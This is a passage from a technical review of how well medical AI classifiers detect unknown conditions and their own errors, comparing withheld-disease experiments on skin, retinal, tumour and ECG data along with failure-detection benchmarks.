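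The assumptions behind these theorems only partly fit mixed recordings. They treat each recording as either known or unknown, but the third patient's recording shows both a known and an unknown condition. Researchers could count every mixed recording as unknown, and the theory would then apply to the warning flag, but not to reporting the atrial fibrillation alongside it.

The training data may also contain unknown conditions. A hospital's recordings of atrial fibrillation probably include some patients with old heart attacks. If nobody labelled the heart attacks, these recordings count as known, and the network learns to treat the combination as familiar. Cleaning the training set would reduce the overlap between known and unknown conditions but not eliminate it, because some old heart attacks leave little or no trace on an ECG.

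The main overlap theorem also requires that some rule makes no errors on known recordings and that some rule, possibly a different one, makes none on unknown recordings. A filter that only accepts or rejects always meets this requirement, because one rule accepts everything and another rejects everything. The theorem therefore applies to such a filter wherever mixed and known recordings overlap. A classifier that must also name the diagnosis will make some errors on known recordings, because its known conditions overlap with one another, so the theorem does not apply to it. Fang and colleagues conjecture that in this case detection may be learnable in special cases even when known and unknown recordings overlap.

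The theorems also apply to detectors that must work for every unknown distribution in a large family, while a hospital faces a limited set of real diseases and may have examples of some. A detector could therefore work well for a particular combination, such as atrial fibrillation with a large scar, even though no detector works for all. How well it works depends on how often the unknown disease changes the recording in ways the known condition alone does not, and only measurements on patients can establish this.

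## Experiments that withhold a condition from training

Nobody can collect test cases of a disease that medicine has yet to discover, so researchers simulate an unknown condition by withholding a known one. Before training, they remove the disease's recordings from the data and its name from the classifier's list of conditions. They then test the classifier on the withheld recordings and on new recordings of the conditions it was trained on, and check whether the withheld ones score as more unfamiliar.

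Recordings of the withheld disease must be removed from training along with its label, because otherwise the network would still learn to treat the disease as familiar. The test recordings of known conditions must also be absent from training. Otherwise a score could perform well just by separating training recordings from all others, whatever disease they show.

Doctors have already diagnosed the withheld cases, so researchers can count how many a detector misses. How far that count applies to a clinic depends on who chose the withheld disease, whether the known and withheld recordings came from the same hospitals and devices, whether anyone tuned the detector on the withheld cases, and whether the test included patients with several diagnoses.

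### Rare skin conditions

Roy and colleagues handled most of these points carefully in their dermatology experiment. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The test set had 1,192 cases of the 26 common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions that were absent from training. No patient appeared in more than one set. The common and rare cases came from the same clinics, so a detector was unlikely to recognise the rare ones by camera or location.

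Of the two detectors trained only on common conditions, the maximum-probability score had an AUROC of 0.721 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.681. Roy and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the smaller conditions, which had too few cases to fit a distribution over 512 features. The other detectors also trained on 68 different rare conditions. Outlier exposure reached 0.729, a single abstention class 0.756 and the hierarchical loss 0.794. An ensemble of five networks that combined two kinds of pre-training had the best result, 0.830.

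For a disease unlike any of those 68, 0.721 is probably the better estimate. Training on a few rare conditions hardly helped. The hierarchical loss scored 0.731 with 17 of them in training and 0.774 with 34. Even with the ensemble, the two groups overlapped a lot. A threshold that put 95 percent of one group on the correct side put 61 percent of the other on the wrong side.

A single figure for 65 diseases can also hide large differences between them. When researchers pool several withheld diseases, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each disease, weighted by number of cases. Suppose 90 of 100 withheld cases come from diseases with an AUROC of 0.90, and the other ten come from one disease that the detector rates as less suspicious than the known conditions, with an AUROC of 0.20. The pooled AUROC is then 0.83, even though the detector nearly always misses the last disease.

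*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) assigns penalty points to different mistakes. A wrong diagnosis adds 1 point, whether the patient's condition is common or rare. Withholding the answer on a common condition adds 0.5, and correct decisions add nothing. The paper's method had a lower penalty than the single abstention class at every threshold plotted.

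Under these penalties, rejection looks better on the test set than it would in practice, because rare conditions make up 44 percent of the test set but only about 20 percent of the full collection. The ensemble diagnosed 76 percent of the common cases correctly. On the test set, the average penalty would be 0.57 points for answering every case and only 0.28 for rejecting every case. With 20 percent rare conditions, the penalties would be 0.39 and 0.40. A clinic with that share of rare conditions would need a much better detector for rejection to reduce the average penalty as much as it does on the test set.

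Unseen skin diseases were still hard to detect in later work. From a collection of 198 skin diseases, Lai and colleagues trained on 40 and withheld 158. Their image-text method, which needs no examples of other diseases, had an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.719 for the best of eight rival methods. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of images of known diseases, it also accepted 74 percent of images of unseen ones. Roy and colleagues used different photographs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but four years later a detector trained without real outliers still scored a little above 0.7.

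The same method did better on two other datasets, reaching 0.858 when Lai and colleagues divided eight kinds of skin lesion into four known and four withheld, and 0.910 on small images of bowel tissue. The withheld lesions included basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, which no developer would leave out of a real product. The tissue categories, such as fat, muscle and tumour, look far less alike than two rashes do. Across the three datasets, the classifier's accuracy on the known categories rose in the same order as detection, from 73 to 88 to 98 percent. This pattern would be expected if detection depends partly on how confidently the classifier handles ordinary cases, but three datasets are too few to confirm that.

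### Eye diseases and images that show no retina

Wang and colleagues tested their evidential retinal classifier on both near and far unknowns, using the same network and threshold, so the results can be compared directly. They trained it on 6,016 photographs in nine categories. The near unknowns were photographs of other retinal diseases, 1,380 from the same five eye clinics as the training photographs and 502 from a public collection. The classifier flagged 86.67 percent of the clinic photographs and 82.27 percent of the public ones.

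The far unknowns were images other than retinal photographs. The classifier flagged 99.8 percent of the cross-sectional retinal scans, 99.0 percent of the retinal blood vessel scans and 96.2 percent of the everyday photographs. It missed at most 4 percent of each of these sets, but 13 to 18 percent of the images of unfamiliar diseases. Pooling all five sets would give a detection rate of about 96 percent, because the everyday photographs and cross-sectional scans outnumber the disease images by more than ten to one.

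At the same threshold, the classifier also wrongly flagged 9.75 percent of new images of known conditions from its own clinics. In the public collection, it flagged 23 percent of images of known conditions and 82 percent of images of unknown ones. Because both groups came from the same collection, a change of source can't explain the difference between them, but it does seem to have more than doubled the false alarm rate.

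A third set showed known conditions with early or ambiguous signs, and the classifier flagged 47.55 percent of these. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease missing from the training data. The classifier would flag about 43 of them. If the other 950 had typical signs, it would flag 93 of those, so about a third of the flagged patients would have an unknown disease. If all 950 had ambiguous signs, it would flag 452 of them, and fewer than one in ten flagged patients would have an unknown disease. An ophthalmologist may well want to see the ambiguous images too, but couldn't tell from the flag alone why an image needs attention.

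A clinic could set the threshold in the same way, but it is less clear that the results are due to the evidential method. Simple entropy from a standard classifier detected slightly more of the unfamiliar diseases in the public collection, although the evidential method did better on most of the other sets.

Some experiments described as tests of unseen conditions instead test images from a new source. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed and unseen conditions in medical images*, Rezaei, Näppi and colleagues (2023) trained a model to separate glaucoma from healthy eyes. For their unseen dataset, they used 800 photographs from another glaucoma competition, with different patients and equipment. High uncertainty on those images shows that the model reacts to a change in image source, not that it would detect a new eye disease.

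### Tumours under the microscope

A digital slide of tumour tissue can contain billions of pixels, and most of the tissue on it may be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, avoid training on such slides by using an image-text model that others have already trained on pathology data. For each known cancer $c$, they combine the model's numbers for a written description, $t_c$, with those for one example slide, $v_c$:

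$$w_c = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} v_c + \tfrac{1}{2} t_c}{\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2} v_c + \tfrac{1}{2} t_c \right\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \max_c \, z(x)^\top w_c$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector representing the new slide, and all vectors are scaled to length one. The score is the slide's similarity to the closest known cancer, and a low score suggests an unknown one. There is no softmax, so a slide that matches every known cancer equally badly still gets a low score.

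The known conditions were the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The AUROC for distinguishing them from cancers of other organs ranged from 0.937 to 0.991. Combining the description with the example slide helped. For cancer of the uterus, the AUROC was 0.879 with the description alone, 0.902 on average with the example slide alone, and 0.937 with both.

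Kahya and colleagues classed uterine cancer as a far unknown. They classed adenocarcinomas of the breast, colon and pancreas as near unknowns because their gland-like structure resembles that of the known lung adenocarcinoma. But uterine cancer was the hardest to detect, while colon cancer reached 0.967 to 0.988. Cancers that look similar to a pathologist are evidently not always similar to the network, so a far unknown in these experiments isn't necessarily easy to detect.

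Lung tissue was a harder test. The new method detected non-cancerous lung tissue, including inflamed or scarred tissue that can resemble cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.975. For rare lung cancers, such as small-cell carcinoma, the AUROC fell to 0.870, still well above the 0.797 of the best conventional method, the Mahalanobis distance. Across the wider tests, the new method beat 40 others that used the same slide features. However, those methods had to work through an image network adapted to read a single list of numbers, which may have reduced their accuracy.

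The slides of rare lung cancers came from a different research consortium than the common ones, so differences in staining and scanning may have helped to separate them. It would have been fairer to compare the 115 rare slides with the 623 slides of the two common cancers that the same consortium supplied. Source seems to matter less for other organs, where AUROCs were 0.937 to 0.989 for unknown slides from the same consortium as the known ones and 0.945 to 0.991 for those from elsewhere.

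Kahya and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on brain tumours, with seven rare types as known and 118 other types as unknown, all from one collection. The AUROC was 0.926, and the threshold that accepted 95 percent of the known slides also accepted 28 percent of the unknown ones. A version that scored small patches without a summary of the whole slide reached an AUROC of only 0.749. Kahya and colleagues suspect that patches leave out the surrounding tissue needed to tell such tumours apart. The 0.926 is among the strongest results for closely related diseases, but the image-text model's training data may have included some of the "unknown" tumours.

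### Tumours identified from DNA

Chemical tags on DNA, called methylation, form patterns that differ between tumour types. An array measures the tags at hundreds of thousands of sites on the DNA, and a classifier compares the pattern with those of known tumours. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on 65 classes of sarcoma, which are tumours of bone and soft tissue, and tested it on brain tumours. They then tested a classifier for 91 classes of brain tumour on sarcomas.

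The detector uses 500 features from inside the classifier. For each known class, it finds the line through the origin that best fits that class's training samples. It then measures the angle between a new sample and the nearest line, which doesn't depend on the sample's distance from the origin. For example, if one class lies along the first axis and another along the second, samples at (3, 4) and (30, 40) both make an angle of 37 degrees with the nearer line, although a plain distance score would differ greatly between them.

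The AUROC for detecting brain tumours with the sarcoma classifier was 0.976, and for detecting sarcomas with the brain tumour classifier it was 0.957. A simple nearest-neighbour distance was almost as good, at 0.974 and 0.951, so the high figures come more from the data and the features than from the particular score. Sarcomas and brain tumours are also only distantly related, so withholding a single class of brain tumour from a classifier trained on the other 90 would be a much stricter test. It would also be closer to what happens when a laboratory encounters a newly described tumour.

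The two collections also used different generations of array, which could separate them even without biological differences. Alom and colleagues could partly check this because six tumour types occur in both collections. The brain collection held 98 samples of these types, and they report low scores for 72. As a group, the shared types still scored higher than the sarcomas used in training, by more than chance would explain. But new sarcomas from the original collection also scored slightly higher than the training samples, so the array can't explain the whole increase. Most of the separation appears to come from diagnosis, and some from the source of the samples.

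Another reason to expect somewhat lower figures in practice is that Alom and colleagues compared several numbers of DNA sites and features, and kept the combination that best detected the withheld tumours. This choice can't have raised the result by much, because the AUROC for brain tumours varied only from 0.946 to 0.975 across these settings.

They also tested 33 samples from hospital patients whose tumours were outside the training data and had misled an existing classifier. That classifier had classified 14 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The new detector separated the 33 from known sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. This is encouraging because a classifier had actually made these mistakes on patient samples, but the sample is small, and samples chosen because they misled one classifier may not represent the unknown tumours that a laboratory usually receives.

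### Heart tracings

ECG experiments on withheld diseases are less convincing so far. Yu and colleagues cut recordings from two public collections of abnormal heart rhythms, MIT-BIH and INCART, into short windows. They trained a small network on some of the conditions and tested it on all of them. They report high sensitivity and specificity for both known and unknown conditions.

However, they tuned the cap on the network's activations using the unknown conditions. Picking the best of 20 caps inflates the result even when the caps are equally good. If each measured AUROC had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest would be about 0.019 too high on average. Neighbouring caps give similar results, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Roy and colleagues avoided tuning on the test diseases by choosing their settings with a separate group of rare conditions.

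In collections of long recordings, windows from one person can also end up in both the training and the test data. A detector can then do well partly by recognising patients, because the network was trained on other windows from the same people. Dividing the data by person prevents this, but in MIT-BIH it leaves few independent examples of each withheld rhythm. The collection contains half-hour recordings from only 47 people, and an uncommon rhythm may come from just a few of them.

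Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues used far more data, 526,656 ECGs from three datasets, in *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2021). They compared six ways to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and simulated how the estimates would work in a clinic. But they gave each ECG a single label although the datasets allow several, as *Study of Uncertainty Quantification Using Multi-Label ECG in Deep Learning Models* (2023) points out.

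Withholding a disease from training is difficult when each recording has only one label, because some patients have more than one condition. For example, a researcher might withhold heart attacks from a dataset that includes a patient with both atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack. Labeling that patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) as atrial fibrillation keeps it in the training data, along with the signs of the heart attack. Labeling it as a heart attack moves it to the unknown group, where a classifier gets no credit for correctly reporting the atrial fibrillation. A larger dataset doesn't help, because it also contains more such patients.

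Of the ECG experiments already described, the one by Ibrahim and colleagues is closest to the problem a clinic faces. Its AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.81 for withheld heart diseases are roughly in the range for unseen skin diseases and well below those for tumours.

### Hospital records and shared benchmarks

Withheld conditions are also hard to detect in tables of laboratory values, vital signs and other hospital measurements. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) kept clinically meaningful groups of patients out of training and found that almost none of a wide range of uncertainty scores detected them convincingly. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2023) then built a larger benchmark, *Unmasking the Chameleons*, from two public collections of intensive-care records. Detecting far unknowns appeared to be a solved problem, but detecting near ones remained open. Scores computed from a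 finished classifier did poorly on their own and improved considerably when combined with distances.

Models trained on such records, unlike image classifiers, usually predict an outcome such as death in hospital, so withholding a group of patients from training does not remove any of the possible answers. A model's prediction for a patient with an unfamiliar kidney disease might still be right. Failing to flag that patient is therefore less clearly a mistake than failing to flag an eye disease for which an image classifier has no label.

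The inventors of a method usually choose which diseases to withhold when testing it. They may try several divisions into known and withheld diseases and publish the one that works, or pick diseases that suit the method. Shared benchmarks address this problem. OpenMIBOOD, a set of medical imaging benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues, fixes the divisions in advance. It covers 14 datasets and compares 24 methods that work on classifiers that are already trained. The methods that do best on everyday photographs were not reliably the best on medical images, which is a good reason to distrust a detector tested only on everyday photographs.

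### How the designs compare

The table sets out the experiments on withheld diseases that report comparable figures.

| Study | Withheld conditions | Result | Same source as the known cases | Settings chosen with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 65 rare skin conditions | AUROC 0.83 | Yes | 66 other rare conditions |
| Lai and colleagues | 158 skin diseases | AUROC 0.73 | Yes | Fixed defaults |
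| Wang and colleagues | Other retinal diseases | 82–87% flagged | Yes for each set | Known conditions only |
| Kahya and colleagues, lung | Rare lung cancers | AUROC 0.87 | No | Fixed defaults |
| Kahya and colleagues, brain | 118 types of brain tumour | AUROC 0.93 | Yes | Fixed defaults |
| Alom and colleagues | Brain tumours or sarcomas | AUROC 0.96–0.98 | No | The withheld tumours |

The highest figures come from the experiment in which the withheld diseases differed most from the known ones, the two groups were measured on different arrays, and the settings were chosen using the withheld cases. All three make detection look easier, although the checks on the shared tumour types suggest that the difference between the diseases matters most. The brain tumour experiment reached a high figure without these advantages, but it used a large model trained on pathology slides. The earlier skin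 experiment had no comparable model for its photographs.

The choice of disease probably matters as much as the choice of method. Replacing harmless lung findings with rare lung cancers as the unseen conditions lowered AUROC by about 0.10, with the same detector and known cancers. In the skin experiments by Lai and colleagues, AUROC differed by 0.12 between the two collections, while on the larger collection their method beat the next-best one by less than 0.02. A hospital that wants to know how a detector will perform should therefore look first for a test on diseases like those it expects to miss.

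These experiments include almost no patients with several diseases. Roy and colleagues removed them. Wang and colleagues assigned one main disease to each photograph. They also dropped images in the public collection that were labelled with signs such as bleeding or fatty deposits, "to avoid confusions caused by multiple morphologic abnormalities". Those signs are common in diabetic eye disease, one of the known conditions, so the dropped images probably included some of the hardest to sort into known and unknown. Each slide or methylation sample is likewise labelled with a single tumour. The published figures describe patients like the one at the clinic whose tracing shows only an old heart attack, and are likely to be too optimistic for the patient who also has atrial fibrillation.

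## Telling unknown conditions from ordinary errors

A high uncertainty score can come from an unknown disease or from a hard case of a known one, such as a faint atrial fibrillation. Most experiments with withheld diseases compare the unknown cases with all known cases, easy and hard, so a good result doesn't show that the score can separate unknown diseases from ordinary errors.

### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

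*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that most detectors confuse unfamiliar inputs with ordinary errors. The paper distinguishes "label uncertainty", which is doubt about the right label, from "OOD uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the input resembles the training data at all. Either can be high while the other is low. A classifier's outputs indicate which known label fits best and by how much, but ordinary training doesn't teach the network to recognize when none of the labels fits.

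One experiment used everyday photographs that each showed objects from several known classes. These photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so they were familiar, but softmax divided the probability among several correct labels. Their average uncertainty was much higher than for other familiar photographs, and the AUROC for telling them from unseen classes was only about 0.6. A multi-label ECG classifier avoids this problem, but a borderline ST segment will still raise its uncertainty.

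A classifier can also give unfamiliar inputs low uncertainty scores. On pictures of striped textures, the uncertainty scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and several kinds of unfamiliar image, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar photographs also accepted an average of more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images.

Epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble measures by how much its members disagree, seems closer to unfamiliarity. The paper objects that if a hospital had unlimited recordings of the known conditions, the data would fully determine the network's weights, and epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input even though unknown diseases would still exist. In a small test with three classes (aeroplanes, dogs and trucks), adding training data did make detection worse, until it was nearly as poor as with a single network. A hospital with a few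 thousand recordings is far from having unlimited data, so disagreement may still be useful there, but a detector that relies on it could get worse as the hospital collects more.

Scores based on distances between features have a related problem. For a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, because the network did not need to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. With larger networks, restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image also worsened detection of other kinds.

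Uncertainty can help identify a classifier's ordinary errors. In an early medical study, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the predictions with dropout left on. Sending the most uncertain 20 percent of the test images to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90 percent, compared with about 87 percent when a random 20 percent were sent.

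The images with the highest dropout uncertainty came mainly from the two severity grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". When Leibig and colleagues moved the line up by one grade, the uncertainty moved with it. The score therefore reflected how hard it was to classify each image as healthy or diseased, and was much less informative about whether the image showed a retina at all. Uncertainty was higher on average for 49,101 everyday photographs than for retinal images, but many retinal images were so ambiguous that the two groups overlapped. An autoencoder fitted to the same network's internal features separated them clearly. Everyday photographs are very different from retinal images, so this result is little evidence that the autoencoder would detect a new eye disease. The dropout score's failure is more informative, because such different images should have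 been easy to detect.

### The case for rejecting both

The distinction might not matter to a clinic if a cardiologist sees both the recordings of unknown conditions and the ones the classifier gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends evaluating the detection of both together, and argues that failures are easier to define than unfamiliarity. For example, people can disagree about whether an unusual breed of ape is unfamiliar to a classifier that separates apes from bears, but they can check whether the classifier identified it correctly.

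The paper recommends measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Researchers rank the recordings from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and average these rates. If the classifier gets only the third of four recordings wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for an AURC of 0.15. Moving the wrong answer to last place lowers the AURC to 0.06. A recording of an unknown disease counts as an error like any other, because no diagnosis on the classifier's list is right.

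The reason for a flag still matters because it affects what people do next. A cardiologist who expects a hard case will weigh the nine listed conditions against one another and may miss a condition that isn't on the list. A developer needs to know whether to collect more examples of the existing conditions or to add a new one.

Flagged cases can help with retraining even when nobody knows why they were flagged. When Barandas and colleagues retrained their ECG ensemble on recordings from other countries, the most uncertain recordings improved it faster than a random selection. About 2,000 of them brought its performance close to the level on its original data. But the retraining used the same nine labels, so the ensemble still had no output for a heart attack.

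### Nine known conditions and two unknown groups

The same study provides the most direct evidence on heart tracings because it tested how well one classifier could both rank errors and detect unknown diseases. Barandas and colleagues trained the classifier on 80 percent of 6,871 Chinese recordings, tuned it on 10 percent, and tested it on the remaining 687. They took the network design from the winner of a 2018 competition on the same data. The recordings with only unknown conditions came from the German PTB-XL collection and included 2,214 with a heart attack and 1,553 with hypertrophy, which here covers thickened heart muscle and enlarged upper chambers.

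The study compared five ways of producing predictions: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, a bootstrapped ensemble and the Laplace approximation, which draws new sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. The highest AUROC was 0.794 for each unknown group. The deep ensemble's total uncertainty reached it for heart attacks, and the epistemic part of the bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty reached it for hypertrophy.

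Scores designed for OOD detection did no better than simple ones. On the single network, plain entropy had an AUROC of 0.767 for heart attacks, against 0.761 for the largest logit, 0.749 for JointEnergy and 0.614 for the Mahalanobis distance. Two general-purpose outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, were close to guessing at 0.524 and 0.502. For hypertrophy, JointEnergy and the largest logit beat entropy by only about 0.01. The epistemic score from dropout had an AUROC of 0.450 for heart attacks, so the dropout runs tended to disagree less about an unknown heart attack than about a known condition. This fits the earlier concern that the runs are too similar.

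The next table covers only the deep ensemble. Its second column shows the gap, in standard deviations, between the average scores of wrong and right answers on the Chinese test recordings. An answer counts as right only if every label is right.

| Score | Gap between wrong and right answers | AUROC, heart attack | AUROC, hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1.49 | 0.781 | 0.752 |
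| Total uncertainty | 1.34 | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Aleatoric part | 1.28 | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Variance between members | 1.25 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Epistemic part | 1.02 | 0.751 | 0.787 |

Maximum probability separates errors best, but total uncertainty is better for heart attacks and variance is better for hypertrophy. If epistemic uncertainty measured unfamiliar disease, it should perform best in both of the last columns, but it performs worst for heart attacks, possibly because they often change the ST segment, for which the classifier has two outputs. The tracing may then look like a borderline case of ST elevation or depression, which makes each network's prediction uncertain without making the predictions disagree.

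Barandas and colleagues also rejected recordings step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and compared the gain in performance with what a perfect ranking of the errors would achieve. Maximum probability came closest to the perfect ranking on the Chinese recordings. On the American and German recordings, epistemic scores did better than aleatoric ones. The scores from OOD research were worse than the others at ranking errors, so they had no clear advantage at either task.

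### One threshold on five sets of recordings

To see how a working system might behave, the team set a threshold on the deep ensemble's variance that rejected 15 percent of the training recordings, and used that threshold throughout.

| Recordings | Share flagged | Share of wrong answers flagged | Share of flags that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, test set | 20.7% | 57.6% | 54.8% |
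| American | 38.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| German, with known conditions | 31.7% | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| German, heart attack only | 63.4% | | |
| German, hypertrophy only | 66.6% | | |

For the known conditions, rejection improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, from 0.856 to 0.915 on the Chinese recordings that remained and by about 0.10 on the American and German ones. But the system still accepted more than a third of the heart attacks.

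It also flagged heart attacks only slightly more often than ordinary errors. It flagged 63.4 percent of heart attacks, compared with 57.6 percent of errors on the Chinese recordings and 55.4 percent on the German ones. A cardiologist can therefore learn almost nothing from a flag about whether the recording shows a heart attack or the classifier made an ordinary error.

Source shift may have inflated the AUROCs, since the known test recordings are Chinese and the unknown ones are German. The flag rates allow a partial check. The rate was 11 points higher for German recordings of known conditions than for Chinese ones, and another 32 points higher for German recordings of heart attacks. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the diagnosis.

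Joining the point for a single threshold to the two ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives a rough estimate of the AUROC. The area is then (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. For heart attacks, this gives 0.71 against the Chinese recordings and 0.66 against the German ones. If the full AUROC fell by as much, the variance score's AUROC would be about 0.72 with both groups from Germany, instead of 0.778. This estimate may be too low, because about half of the recordings in the two foreign collections also show a condition outside the nine, and flagging those would be correct.

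The 11-point rise seems to come mainly from the classifier's difficulty with the German recordings, and only slightly from the change of source itself. The published rates imply that the classifier got about 39 percent of the German recordings wrong, compared with 20 percent of the Chinese ones. If the score had flagged right and wrong answers at exactly the Chinese rates, the extra errors alone would have raised the share of flagged recordings to about 30 percent.

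### A clinic with 1,000 recordings

The example below applies the same rates to a clinic that reads 1,000 tracings, of which 50 show only an old heart attack and 950 show only known conditions.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown heart attack | 32 | 18 |
| Known condition, wrong answer | 108 | 79 |
| Known condition, correct answer | 89 | 674 |

The system flags 197 of the 950 tracings (20.7 percent). The study's "uncertainty precision" of 0.548 means that the system classified 108 of these incorrectly and 89 correctly. It also flags 63.4 percent of the 50 heart attacks, which brings the total to about 228 flagged tracings (the rows add up to slightly more because of rounding).

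If every heart attack counts as a failure, the classifier alone would fail on 237 of 1,000 patients. With rejection, it reports on 772 patients and fails on 97 of them, which lowers the failure rate from 24 to 13 percent. This is a clear success by the standard of *A Call to Reflect*, but only one in seven flagged patients is having a heart attack, and 18 heart attacks go unflagged.

The flags would also be a poor way to detect a new disease. Without any heart attacks, the system would flag about 207 of 1,000 tracings, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 13, so a rise to 228 could easily go unnoticed. If only 1 percent of patients had the unknown disease, it would account for about six of 211 flags.

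The 5 percent figure is invented, and the example contains no mixed recordings. It also combines known patients who resemble the Chinese test set with heart attacks that resemble the German ones, a combination no real clinic would have. Using the German rates for everyone gives about 333 flags, made up of 203 ordinary errors, 98 correct answers and the same 32 heart attacks. The share of flags due to an unknown disease then drops below 10 percent.

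### When the better detector is worse at referral

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) separated the two tasks more deliberately in a study of fetal ultrasound, *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They started with a classifier that identifies which part of the fetus an image shows: abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They then trained other networks on the same images to recognise the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's weight group. The four tasks, each with eight uncertainty methods and five repeats, gave 160 networks. The researchers used each network's uncertainty to look for unfamiliar images.

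Some of the unfamiliar images showed the same four body parts but came from another hospital or from less advanced scanners. The scanner networks detected these best with almost every method. Other images showed different parts of the fetus. The body-part classifier was by far the best at detecting those from the original collection, but the scanner networks were slightly better on those from a second collection. Wong and colleagues suggest that different probes or settings made some of the images from the second collection easier to detect. Changing the source of the images was enough to change which detector did best, which is a reason for caution about the ranking of scores in the ECG study.

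Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide which images the body-part classifier should leave to a person. The classifier's own uncertainty generally gave the highest accuracy on the remaining images, even for the hospitals and scanners that the scanner networks had been better at detecting. An image from an unfamiliar scanner can be easy to classify, and referring an easy image does not improve accuracy. The test included only images of the four known body parts, so it measures how well the scores catch ordinary errors after a change of source, but not how well they catch unknown anatomy. Wong and colleagues recommend judging scores by OOD detection when the purpose is to monitor whether a system's inputs have changed, and by referral performance when the purpose is to decide which patients a doctor should see.

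### Benchmarks for catching failures

Larger comparisons support the view that the two tasks differ. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical image collections that contained only known conditions. On every collection, it was possible to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.75. No score consistently beat the softmax probability of the predicted class. Ensembles and other methods with a good record in OOD detection were not reliably better at finding ordinary errors, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

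Good calibration, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, does not guarantee good error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers that ranked their answers by confidence in the same order, one well calibrated and the other badly overconfident. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

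*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* adds tests with unseen classes, image corruption and unfamiliar variants of known classes, mostly using everyday photographs. Softmax confidence was again the best or nearly the best score, except on unseen classes. Scores from OOD research did best on unseen classes that were very different from the known ones, but lost most of their advantage when the classes were similar. The results also contradict the usual view that epistemic uncertainty is better than aleatoric uncertainty for detecting unseen classes. In one test on wildlife photographs, where 40 percent of the classes were absent from training, the AURC (lower is better) was 21.8 percent with the epistemic part of the dropout uncertainty and 17.5 percent with the aleatoric part.

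Softmax's poor reputation may be due partly to rounding. Computers usually store its probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many very confident answers to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. For one network and one set of small photographs, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Comparisons that ignore this rounding can overstate a competing score's advantage over softmax.

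Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, applied the same approach to four biomedical tasks. One network classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. With softmax confidence, its AURC was 0.5 percent on familiar types of lesion and 49.3 percent on types absent from training. Unlike the old heart attack, these unfamiliar lesions did belong to one of the classifier's categories, but its most confident answers were wrong about half the time. Even the best of the nine confidence scores had an AURC of 45.5 percent on them. That same score was the worst of the nine on lung nodules with unfamiliar features, at 20.2 percent compared with 12.1 percent for softmax confidence. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can reliably prevent such failures.

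The benchmarks measure success differently. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid the AURC because it improves when the classifier becomes more accurate, even if the score is no better at ranking. *A Call to Reflect* recommends it because an AUROC for errors can improve when a method makes the classifier worse, provided the extra errors are easy to spot. Both objections are correct, so it makes sense to report both measures along with the classifier's accuracy. But neither measure shows whether a rejected recording contained an unknown disease.

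More recent work has mostly looked at failures in general. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) alters each chest X-ray slightly and measures how much the network's internal representation changes. This score is meant to catch confident but unstable answers, which confidence and OOD scores tend to miss. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) rates its candidate scores by how well they separate correct decisions from failures, also without a separate group for unknown diseases.

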